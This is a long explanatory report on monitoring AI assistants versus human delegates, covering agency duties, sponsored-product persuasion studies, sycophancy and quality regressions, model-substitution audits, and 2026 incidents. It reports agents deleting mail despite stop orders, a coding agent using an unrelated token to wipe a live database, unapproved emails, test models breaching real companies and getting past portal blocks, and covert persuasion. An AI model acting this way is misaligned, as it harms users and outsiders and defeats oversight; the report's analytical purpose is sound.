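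The duty of disclosure requires a delegate to make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that the delegate knows, or should know, the principal would want, even if the principal doesn't ask. Some of the assistants that Zhou and colleagues tested noted a problem with a booking and then left it out of their report. A human delegate who did this would probably have broken the duty.

Delegates must also keep accounts of the money and property they handle for the principal, and keep both separate from their own. If the accounts are poor, courts tend to resolve doubts against the delegate. The principal doesn't need to watch each payment, because the delegate has to explain where the money went.

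None of these duties binds an assistant directly. Under the Restatement, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it and can't be a legal agent. Kolt thinks the problems agency law deals with apply to assistants better than its remedies do, and Genasci Smith and colleagues would place the duty of loyalty on the companies behind the assistant.

The duty to keep accounts looks the easiest to transfer from human delegates to assistants, because a harness can already record payments and much else. Disclosure is harder because nobody agrees on what a model knows, although judging the model by what it should have known avoids that question. Loyalty is the hardest to check from outside, because it depends on which offers the assistant rejected.

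### The comparison point by point

| | Human delegate | AI assistant | Easier to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Often money or saved effort, which tells the principal where to look | Often none, because the cause is a misreading, a lost instruction or planted text | Human |
| Reputation | Can lose a job, a licence or future clients | Has none of its own, though its provider does | Human |
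| Colleagues | See some of the work and may report it | None by default, though monitors and other assistants can help | Human |
| Speed | Works slowly enough for others to step in | Can take hundreds of actions before anyone looks | Human |
| Completeness of records | Patchy, and the delegate often writes them | The harness can record every action that passes through it | Assistant |
| Ability to rerun a task | Poor, because the person remembers the first time | Good, if someone has saved the starting state | Assistant |
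| Faults shared across copies | People make different mistakes, so they can check each other | Copies can share a mistake, but one discovery may apply to all of them | Human for a single user, assistant for the provider |

A motive narrows an investigator's search. An employer who suspects theft looks at payments, refunds and stock. But an assistant that misreads its instructions can make errors anywhere, including where nobody gains from them. If the provider has a financial interest, the user at least knows to look at purchases.

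Reputation works through the prospect of future business. Klein and Leffler (1981) argue in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that the threat of ending the relationship enforces a promise. A plumber who overcharges gains once and loses years of work if the customer finds out. Similarly, a provider loses revenue when a user cancels a subscription, but a user who doesn't notice that the assistant has departed from intended behaviour has no reason to cancel over it.

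An assistant that works faster than a human makes more mistakes before anyone checks its work, even if its error rate is the same. Suppose a clerk makes 50 decisions a day, gets 1% of them wrong, and has the work checked every evening. The clerk will usually have made no mistakes or one by each check. An assistant with the same error rate that makes 50 decisions a minute will have made about 240 after eight hours.

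A second opinion from a copy of the same model is easy to get, but it is less useful if the copies share faults. Two reviewers who each miss 40% of departures will both miss only 16% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 40% if the second is a copy that misses the same ones. Copies can miss the same departures without any agreement between them, whereas people do so mainly when they conspire. In ACFE's cases, frauds by three or more people caused a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for people acting alone. One likely reason is that colleagues who should have checked each other were helping each other.

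An assistant's misconduct is harder to suspect than a person's but easier to reconstruct. For an ordinary user, the assistant is probably harder to monitor, because reconstruction starts only after someone suspects a problem. A company with complete logs and staff to examine them may already find assistants easier to monitor than people.

### Where the assistant has the advantage

Dishonest employees usually tamper with the evidence. In fraud cases studied by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), 39% of perpetrators created false physical documents, 28% altered electronic ones, and only 11% made no attempt at concealment. Employees can do this because they write many of the records of their own work. If the harness (the software that runs the assistant) writes the log and the assistant can't edit it, the assistant can't use most of these methods.

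Complete observation is also easier to accept for an AI assistant than for a human delegate. An employer who recorded an accountant's every keystroke would face privacy objections and might drive good staff away. An assistant won't resign, although the people whose messages it reads still have a claim to privacy.

The biggest advantage is that an investigator can repeat the assistant's work. If the user discovers that the lender's letter is gone, someone with a copy of that morning's inbox can give the same assistant the same request 20 times. If it deletes the letter in 18 of them, the cause is a consistent misreading rather than bad luck. The investigator can then change one thing at a time, such as the sender's name or the word "offer" in the subject line, until the deletions stop. Nobody can do this with a human secretary, who would remember the letter and realise it was a test.

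If the fault appears in only 10% of runs, 20 reruns will all miss it about 12% of the time, so a clean set of reruns doesn't prove that the log is wrong. A rerun may also differ from the original because web pages change and the provider may have replaced the model. The investigator should work on an isolated copy, or the rerun could send the emails again.

The user can apply the same method before delegating real work. A candidate for a secretarial job might spend an hour on a trial task, whereas an assistant can work through 500 practice inboxes overnight, including rare cases such as a lender's letter that looks like an advertisement. The results apply to every copy of that version running with the same harness and settings. They may not hold after an update, which can change an assistant's behaviour far more abruptly than a person's habits usually change.

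Users can seldom rerun an assistant's task, because they would need the original state of the mailbox, the exact instructions the model received and access to the same version of the model. A mail service could save a restorable copy of the mailbox at the start of each session, but the assistant's provider would have to supply the instructions and access to the model.

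## Which departures can no single user notice?

Rerunning a task helps a user who already suspects a problem, but some departures give no grounds for suspicion because each instance looks like good service. The assistant might book a pleasant hotel that pays the assistant's provider a commission, overpraise a business plan, or answer a little less carefully than it did a month ago. The user has one result and nothing to compare it with.

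An assistant that secretly favours a sponsor breaks the user's unstated expectation of loyalty. Flattery can break the developer's own rules. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages flattery. A weaker answer is usually a mistake rather than a departure, but a provider that changes the model without notice breaks the reasonable expectation that the same name means the same service.

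### How many bookings reveal a tilt?

Suppose that a sponsor's hotel is the best choice for 20% of a traveller's trips, but the assistant books it for 30%. Over 12 trips, an unbiased assistant would book it 2.4 times on average and the biased one 3.6 times. The traveller could easily mistake a gap that small for chance. The unbiased assistant would book the hotel four or more times in about a fifth of 12-trip sets, and the biased one in about half.

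To separate the two, an investigator can compare bookings made while the sponsorship is in force with bookings made without it. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These two choices correspond to the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of bookings needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290.

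Someone who books six hotels a year would need 48 years to fill one group. A traveller who somehow knew that the right share was exactly 20% would not need the second group, but would still need about 137 bookings, which would take 23 years. By contrast, 580 travellers could fill both groups with one booking each.

| Share of trips on which the tilted assistant books the sponsor's hotel | Bookings needed in each group |
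|---|---|
| 22% | about 6,500 |
| 25% | about 1,100 |
| 30% | about 290 |
| 40% | about 80 |
| 60% | about 20 |

### Do people notice advertising in a conversation?

People miss even the large tilts at the bottom of that table. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers each choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 in January and February 2026. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

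| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

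A participant's detection score is the share of the products they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and these zeros account for most of the low scores. Only 22.3% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did usually named sponsored books. Labels and a warning roughly doubled the detection score but didn't significantly reduce the share of people who chose a sponsored book.

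Much of the persuasion was in how the chatbots described the unsponsored books. They added caveats or wrote flat descriptions, and these two features predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any praise did. A user who knows nothing about a book can't easily object to a dull description of it.

Satisfaction ratings didn't reveal the problem either. People who used a chatbot rated the experience more highly than people who used the search page. When the researchers offered participants a dollar in place of the book, the share who kept the book didn't differ reliably between the groups. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, that share fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups.

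Salvi and colleagues told the models to persuade, so their results show what a provider could do and how few people would notice, but not that any provider does it. The books cost ten dollars or less, and people might look harder at a more expensive purchase. On the other hand, these participants saw several books and made the choice themselves. An assistant that reserves a hotel on its own may show the user only the one it chose.

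An earlier experiment with older models had a similar result. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot, which included product placements in its answers to most of them. Most people in the advertising groups noticed brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of those whose chatbot carried a disclosure missed it.

### Influence without an order to persuade

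A model can also favour a product without being told to sell it. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, researchers gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 medical cases, sometimes preceded by a clearly labelled drug advertisement. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds*, the models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the advertisement and 35% without it. They acknowledged the advertisement in only 29.9% of a subset of written answers.

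The models generally did not favour the advertised drug when it was clearly inferior, but they shifted towards it when several treatments were reasonable. A doctor who checked any one answer would therefore have found it acceptable. HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) quotes a news release in which the lead researcher, Mahmud Omar, said he was surprised by how reasonable the answers often appeared. The effect also differed between companies. In an earlier version of the study, Google's models shifted most and Anthropic's comparatively little.

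OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. Portfolio's *Megbízhatunk-e a chatbot ajánlásában, ha közben reklámbevételt termel?* (2026) reports that they appear apart from the answer and, according to OpenAI, don't influence the answer. A study described in Kommersant's *ChatGPT не дружит с рекламной выручкой* found that advertisers earned $0.52 for each dollar they spent on ChatGPT advertisements, compared with $3.40 for Google search. Its researchers suggest that OpenAI could raise its advertising income by integrating advertisements more closely into answers, at the risk of losing users' trust.

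Users have one easy defence, which is to ask the assistant for a table comparing the options. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a request of about thirty tokens removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested, except when the sponsored product was harmful, where comparing offers doesn't help. The user has to ask before the assistant books anything, and the table can include only the offers the assistant found.

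### The update that flattered everyone

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. VentureBeat (2025) reported complaints that it praised almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began to withdraw the update the next day.

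Flattery is hard to recognise in a single conversation, because a user's plan might deserve the praise. In Mittal and colleagues' survey, people recalled flattery only when reminded. The April update was unusual because it was both sudden and extreme. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and people who posted the absurd praise they received could see that others had received it too. They would have had much less to compare if the flattery had increased slowly.

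OpenAI's tests had looked good, but its automatic evaluations included none for flattery. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. People often like agreeable answers, so that trial could hardly have exposed the problem. The company had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which probably made the flattery worse. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the numbers were positive, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

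A user can check for flattery by presenting the same plan in two new conversations, once as their own and once as a rival's. If the assistant praises the plan in the first conversation and criticizes it in the second, the praise is unreliable. This tests only one plan on one day, and showing that the model has changed requires many such pairs, repeated before and after an update.

### The faults of August and September 2025

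Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes changes that were accidental and much less uniform. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. A routine change on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Two more faults began in late August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the system drop the most probable next word.

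Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation. To see why, suppose users complain about 1% of normal answers and 10% of misrouted ones (both rates are invented). If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the complaint rate rises only from 1% to 1.07%, and detecting that rise takes about 310,000 answers from each period, according to the formula from the hotel example. If 16% are misrouted, the rate rises to 2.44%, and about 1,300 answers from each period are enough.

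The reports also contradicted each other. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. The routing tended to send a user's later messages to the same wrong server, so some people repeatedly got poor responses while others saw nothing unusual. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The company began investigating in late August because the complaints persisted, and it says specific examples from users helped it isolate the faults.

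### Did the next case go better?

In September 2025 Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its live systems. The following spring, users complained again that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces those complaints to three changes in its products:

- On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, to shorten delays. It reversed this on 7 April.
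- On 26 March, a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for an hour began clearing it at every turn, which made the assistant forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to write less, which made the assistant worse at coding. It removed this on 20 April.

As in the first episode, the complaints looked like normal variation, and neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the faults at first, partly because many employees used a different build from the public one. Engineers later removed the standing instructions line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed that the instruction to write less had caused a 3% drop. A company's own tests can therefore find such a fault if somebody runs the right one on the version that customers use.

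Anthropic deliberately lowered the reasoning setting, which made answers faster but somewhat worse, although it writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. A user can't tell a weaker model from a strong one that has less time to think.

### Complaints can rise when nothing has changed

Users' standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models. It used only models whose versions stayed fixed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

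The rise also appeared when the researchers followed the same voters over time, and differences in the questions didn't explain it. People's preferences between models hardly changed in 2024. The most likely explanation is that better models had raised people's expectations, so an assistant that stays the same will seem to get worse.

Some recent complaints about AI assistants are impossible to interpret. In autumn 2026, more than 60% of the 1,200-plus voters in a poll by the technology site Android Authority said Google's Gemini had got worse. Centrum.cz's *Google má problém* notes that the voters chose to take part and that nobody has confirmed a cause. Google says the app can choose a model based on how difficult a request is, and that paying users who reach certain limits may continue on a less capable one. A real decline, rising user expectations or automatic switching could each produce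 this result.

Comparison with unchanged models can help separate these explanations. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models to estimate how much harsher people had become each month, the average rise for a given model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A service that collects complaints could do the same by asking its volunteers to rate some answers from an old, unchanged model without telling them which ones.

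### Testing for a substituted model

A company that serves someone else's model through an API might secretly run a different one. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the company may replace a large model with a smaller or compressed version to save money, or redirect requests to another version when the requested one is busy.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test in which an auditor runs a genuine copy of the model and compares its answers with the service's. Suppose the auditor collects 99 answers from the genuine copy for each prompt, adds one from the service, and ranks all 100 by a numerical score. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any place from 1 to 100. If the service's answers land in the bottom ten places for 30% of prompts instead of about 10%, the service is probably running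 something else.

An outsider can compare a deployed model's answers with those of a trustworthy copy without the company's cooperation, using only ordinary access to the service. But this works only for models that developers publish for anyone to run. For a closed model such as Claude or GPT, an outsider could save a large set of answers on release day and repeat the same prompts every week. A shift in the answers would show that something had changed, but not what it was or whether it was for the worse.

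A dishonest company could recognise unusual test prompts and send them to the genuine model, so auditors need prompts that look like everyday traffic. They also need to test the product people use. In spring 2026, Anthropic's faults affected Claude Code and related products but not its API, so a test of the API would have missed them. To check whether an audit works, researchers could ask a cooperating host to swap the model on secretly chosen days, then count how many of those days the auditor identifies and how many normal days it wrongly flags.

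### Test purchases by outsiders

An auditor can look for commercial bias by sending the same request many times and recording what the assistant chooses. If the assistant makes purchases, this requires accounts on the consumer product, money or cancellable bookings, and a list of who pays the provider. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations by AI systems, notes that most earlier research used APIs and queries written by researchers rather than the interfaces consumers see. In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) examine who sees advertisements on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans. Outsiders can count visible advertisements far more easily than they can measure bias within an answer.

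The main difficulty is that nobody outside knows the baseline, which here is a 20% share for the sponsor's hotel. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) avoids this by changing only the message and keeping the traveller and trip the same. One model is shown the seller's commission and writes a sales message. A second model, playing the traveller, reads either that message or a plain list of facts, and a fixed rule then determines whether the traveller accepts.

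The sales message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points over 143 pairs with one of the two models that played the traveller. The published figures imply that 12 decisions switched towards acceptance and one switched away. Pairing reduces the number of decisions needed to detect such a shift because differences between travellers cancel out. Real bookings might shift much less, because the travellers were simulated, the models were small, and Liu chose trips close to the threshold, where a message could easily tip the decision.

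This design also needs someone who can run the assistant with and without the commission information. The provider can, but it earns the commission, so a regulator would have to order the test or get access to run it. Auditors without that access can look for offers that need no baseline. If two sites sell the same room on the same terms and the assistant repeatedly books through a partner site that charges more, it isn't serving the user. This check reveals crude steering, but detecting a preference between two good hotels would still require hundreds of bookings.

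Providers' usual measurements are a poor substitute for an audit. A company that compares two versions of its assistant by how many users book hotels will see the same gain whether the assistant finds better hotels or sells worse ones more persuasively. An audit method should be tested by having a provider build versions with secret biases of 0, 5 and 10 percentage points and asking the auditor to identify each one.

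### Shared reports and published notices

Pooling user reports requires the least access, but a complaint without details is nearly useless. A useful report gives the date, the product and version, the request, the result, and some count of the tasks that went well. For a purchase, it should also include the offers the assistant rejected, if the trace or log shows them.

Anthropic has published the dates of six faults and changes, so researchers could test this method fairly. They could run an alarm over public posts from 2025 and 2026 and measure how soon after each date it would have sounded. Months without a known fault would show how often it gives false alarms. If it wouldn't have sounded before Anthropic responded in late August 2025, users would gain little from it.

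Users can learn from a change notice when to look for differences, but only the provider can write one, and only about changes it knows of. OpenAI expected the flattering update to have a subtle effect, so it didn't announce it. It later promised to announce even subtle changes. Anthropic didn't know about its routing error for weeks. Once it had found the faults, it posted dated entries on a public status page, such as *Model output quality* (2025), which helped users explain work they had already received. Outsiders can check whether notices are complete by running the weekly comparison described above and counting the shifts that no notice explains.

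Users may still miss a notice. Anthropic explained the lower reasoning setting in a message inside Claude Code, and later added reminders and a control to change it, but most users left it unchanged. In April, Fortune (2026) was still reporting accusations that the company hadn't been candid about the changes.

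## How late are departures noticed, and can the harm be undone?

The harm from late discovery depends on how much the assistant does before anyone notices and whether its actions can still be reversed. A notice that arrives weeks after a fault can explain what went wrong, but by then the assistant may already have sent emails or transferred money. In incidents documented in 2026, the delay before discovery ranged from seconds to months.

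### Six incidents from 2026

| Incident | What the system did | Who noticed, and from what evidence where known | Delay | Could anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, February | Trashed and archived hundreds of emails without approval | The user, who watched it happen | Almost none, but she couldn't stop it from her phone | Probably, since users can usually restore trashed and archived mail |
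| Coding assistant at PocketOS, 24 April | Deleted the company's live database | The company's founder | Under 10 minutes | Yes, but recovery took about three days |
| Instinct, August | Sent an email without approval | The account's owner | By the next day | No |
| Instinct, August | Summarised a user's emails after she withdrew access | The user, from the summary itself | Three hours after she withdrew access | Only by deleting the company's copies |
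| Anthropic's security tests, from April | Broke into three organisations' systems | Anthropic, from records of past tests | About three to four months for the earliest | In part, since owners can change passwords but can't recall copied data |
| OpenAI's internal research, 19 June | Opened non-public files on an Australian government portal | OpenAI, from a review of past runs | Up to 54 days, then 29 more before OpenAI told the government | No, for the files it read |

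The last two rows cover models that Anthropic and OpenAI ran internally or in tests, not personal assistants. These models ran without the usual safeguards of the companies' public products. They are useful here because the developers had records of what the models had done and still took months to find or report the problem.

### When the user finds out quickly

Summer Yue saw OpenClaw clearing her inbox and repeatedly told it to stop. It carried on until she ran to her computer and killed the processes, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The posts the article quotes don't mention whether she got all the messages back.

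Yue had taken precautions. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and Windows Central reports that she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find. But the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, which she blamed for losing her instruction to wait. Testing an assistant before trusting it with real mail therefore requires a practice inbox as large as the real one.

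*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes a deletion at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its author, Jer Crane, founded the company. Cursor, a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test copy of the company's system when a password problem blocked it. It found an access token, a kind of digital key, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live database and its backups.

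Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

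Instinct, an invitation-only personal assistant, did less damage, but less of it could be undone. Without asking, it sent what the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton called an "innocuous email" from her account. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) quotes her as saying, "One unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero." She disconnected her email. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026) reports that the company later said it had made changes to prevent some actions.

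Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, disconnected Instinct from her Google account and received a summary of her inbox three hours later. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026) says that Instinct had kept copies of her emails for later searches, and that the newest copy predated the disconnection. The evidence therefore doesn't show that Instinct kept reading her account. But Vo learned about the copies only because Instinct used them to send her a summary.

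### When the developer holds the records

Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during exercises that required them to find a piece of data hidden on another machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real internet domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company, took passwords and keys, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026).

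In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 real systems. This outside check caught part of the problem quickly, but Anthropic didn't learn of the break-in until July.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic reports its AI models breached production systems of three organizations*, Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, found the three cases the next day and told the affected organisations on 27 July. It started looking only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. The review covered 141,006 runs but found the cases quickly, so most of the delay came from nobody having looked. O'Neill and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*,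 report that Anthropic admitted it could have done more to review its network logs and transcripts. The organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed the breaches either.

OpenAI's case had a second delay, between discovery and notification. A model researching medical spending got past blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

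- On 19 June, Australian time, the model entered the portal.
- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff saw the email during a daily check of a public inbox.
- On 15 September, the agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline.

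The sequence took 88 days. Discovery took up to 54 of them, OpenAI was silent for another 29, and the agency responded over the last five. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the US date when the model got in. Better monitoring might have shortened discovery, but the 29 days of silence depended on when OpenAI chose to write, and to whom. A user whose provider discovers a departure likewise depends on the provider to tell them.

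### Why these cases can't give a typical delay

In the four cases that involved products, someone noticed within about a day. We can't conclude that users usually notice so soon, because undiscovered incidents don't get publicised, and a person who discovers one after six months may no longer be able to show that the assistant caused it.

The people who came forward also had an audience. Yue directs alignment work at Meta, and the other three are founders. A less prominent Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported on the company's support forum that Railway's built-in assistant had deleted a database when asked to analyse a connection error, but the thread, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, has no replies. Small departures that users spot and fix within a minute are probably missing from public accounts as well, because they aren't interesting enough to write about.

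Selection can therefore make the delays in the table look longer or shorter than is typical, so their average would be meaningless. For the same reason, we can't conclude that assistants' departures are detected sooner than human frauds, which last a median of 12 months before detection. We can still learn from the cases how harm builds up and which protections would have reduced it.

### What a month's delay costs

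Suppose an assistant makes ten payments a day, 2% of them are wrong, and each wrong payment loses $50. The expected loss is

10 × 0.02 × $50 = $10 a day.

A user who notices after a week has lost $70 on average, and one who notices after 30 days has lost $300. Actual losses vary a lot with luck. The chance that all 70 payments in a week are correct is 0.98^70, or about 24%, so a user could check one week's statement perfectly, find nothing wrong and decide that no further checks are necessary.

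The harm from noticing a deletion late can rise suddenly instead of steadily. If a mail service empties the trash after 30 days, a user can restore a deleted letter from their mortgage lender in a minute on day 29 but may have lost it for good by day 31.

When a password leaks, a delay in noticing gives outsiders time to use it. Noticing within an hour can prevent nearly all the harm, because the user can change the password. The companies in Anthropic's tests couldn't do this while they didn't know that a model had taken their credentials.

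At PocketOS, almost all the harm came after the discovery, because recovery took days and noticing the problem took only minutes. Faster detection would have prevented very little of it. A plan for reducing harm has to cover recovery as well as detection, since customers are without their records until someone restores the data.

### Permissions and spending caps

Users who can't notice departures sooner can restrict what an assistant is able to do in the meantime. These incidents show where particular restrictions would have helped, but not how much harm such restrictions prevent in ordinary use. The clearest measurement so far comes from Caper, which greatly reduced harm by trying out commands in an isolated workspace, though this result is from its designers' own benchmark.

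The simplest restriction is to withhold a permission the job doesn't need. Claude can archive a Gmail user's messages or move them to the trash but can't permanently delete them, according to Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox*. If Claude misread "clear my inbox", the user would still have time to find the lender's letter.

PocketOS had created its token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete databases. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project or to one environment, such as the test copy. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both men could be partly right. A token limited to the test copy should have protected the live database, but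 Crane also wanted tokens limited by operation, so that one for managing web addresses could never delete anything.

PocketOS also had written rules against destructive actions, and the assistant recited them after breaking them. Crane calls such rules "advisory, not enforcing". Withholding permission for an action works even if the model ignores its instructions, but the permission has to be withheld from every key the assistant can find on the computer, including keys the user didn't mean to give it.

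Narrow permissions reduce harm in advance but can't undo it. An assistant allowed to read private mail and fill in web forms can still disclose a secret, and withdrawing access later won't make it secret again. Withdrawing access also didn't erase the copies Instinct had made of Vo's emails. Narrow permissions also make the assistant less useful, because some jobs stop halfway when it lacks a permission nobody expected it to need. Users also have to understand what each permission does, which was difficult even for the founder of a software company.

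Spending caps limit the worst case but do little to prevent small, regular losses. If the ten daily payments in the example are all about $50, the assistant needs to spend about $15,000 in 30 days. A monthly cap has to allow that much, so it won't stop $300 of wrong payments. It would stop an assistant that got stuck from paying the same $50 bill a thousand times.

A separate, tighter cap on payments to anyone the user hasn't paid before would interfere less with regular bills. No cap can recover money the assistant has already spent within the limit. A cap can also block a proper purchase at a bad moment, such as a last-minute flight that costs more than usual.

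### Holding periods and drafts

A holding period delays a command's effect. When PocketOS lost its database, Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours if a person made them through its website. Commands sent directly by other software, including the assistant's, took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to those commands as well. In Abdelwahab's simplified example of the code, the software calculates a deletion time and marks the volume as scheduled for deletion, so the owner can cancel before then.

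This helps only if someone notices before the period ends. In the payments example, suppose the user can cancel any wrong payment still on hold. If the user notices after *T* days and the holding period is *H* days, the expected loss is $10 × (*T* − *H*), or nothing if *H* is at least *T*.

| When the user notices | No hold | 3-day hold | 14-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 days | $30 | $0 | $0 |
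| After 7 days | $70 | $40 | $0 |
| After 30 days | $300 | $270 | $160 |

A three-day hold prevents about 43% of the loss for someone who checks weekly, but only a tenth for someone who checks monthly. Railway's 48-hour window would have been enough for Crane, who noticed within minutes. It would have been too short for a company that had the same deletion on a Friday afternoon and first looked on Monday morning. The window would be far more useful if the hosting company warned the owner directly, not through the assistant. Abdelwahab's post gives no figures on how many deletions customers have cancelled.

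Holding periods suit deletions because few people need something to disappear immediately. A two-day hold does require two more days of storage, and it keeps private data after its owner wanted it gone. Delays cause more trouble for payments and bookings, since a bill may become overdue or the last seat on a flight may sell. A hold can't help after a leak, because the recipient already has the information.

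The assistant can also write a message as a draft and leave the user to send it. If the user does nothing, a held message goes out when the delay ends, whereas a draft stays unsent. Drafts are therefore safer for users who rarely check, and would have prevented the email that Instinct sent for Stanton.

Engadget points out that when an assistant can send messages without asking, the recipient may well find a mistake before the user does. Having it write drafts instead prevents this only if the user reads them. If twenty arrive at once, people may send them as carelessly as they click through approval prompts. Drafts also remove much of the convenience, because the assistant can't settle a meeting time while the user is asleep. A reasonable compromise would be to let the assistant send routine replies to people the user has chosen and leave everything else as drafts.

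### Snapshots and undo

A snapshot is a saved copy of data from a particular moment. It can reverse an action that nobody anticipated, such as a deletion through a route that the permissions didn't cover. The user only has to notice the action before the copy expires.

Where backups are stored matters as much as how often they are made. PocketOS's recent backups were in the volume that the assistant deleted, so the deletion removed them too. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps backups at another site in case a data centre fails, and the deletion had made PocketOS's backups appear unavailable. The key an assistant uses for its work shouldn't also let it delete backups.

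Users may also struggle to find out whether recovery is possible. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, a customer asked about data deleted on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replied that deleting data this way was immediate and permanent. That case may not have involved an assistant, and the technical details may have differed. But Crane had complained in public to a large audience, which gave Railway a strong reason to look harder. Most users won't have such an audience, so they should find out what their provider can restore before they lose any data.

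Restoring an old copy also removes every change made since. When Crane restored the three-month-old backup, his newest customers disappeared from the database but remained in the separate payment system, which was still billing them. He expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix. An assistant that works across email, a calendar and a bank account can cause the same problem, because restoring the calendar doesn't cancel the payments. Letting users undo one action at a time would help, because they could restore the lender's letter without losing the day's other changes.

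Nobody can take back a sent message or a disclosed secret, even with a snapshot of the earlier state. The user can only apologise, change a leaked password or ask the recipient to delete what they received. Snapshots reduce the assistant's usefulness very little, because it can still work at full speed. But they take up storage, and each one is another copy of private data that someone has to protect.

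### A stop control that works from anywhere

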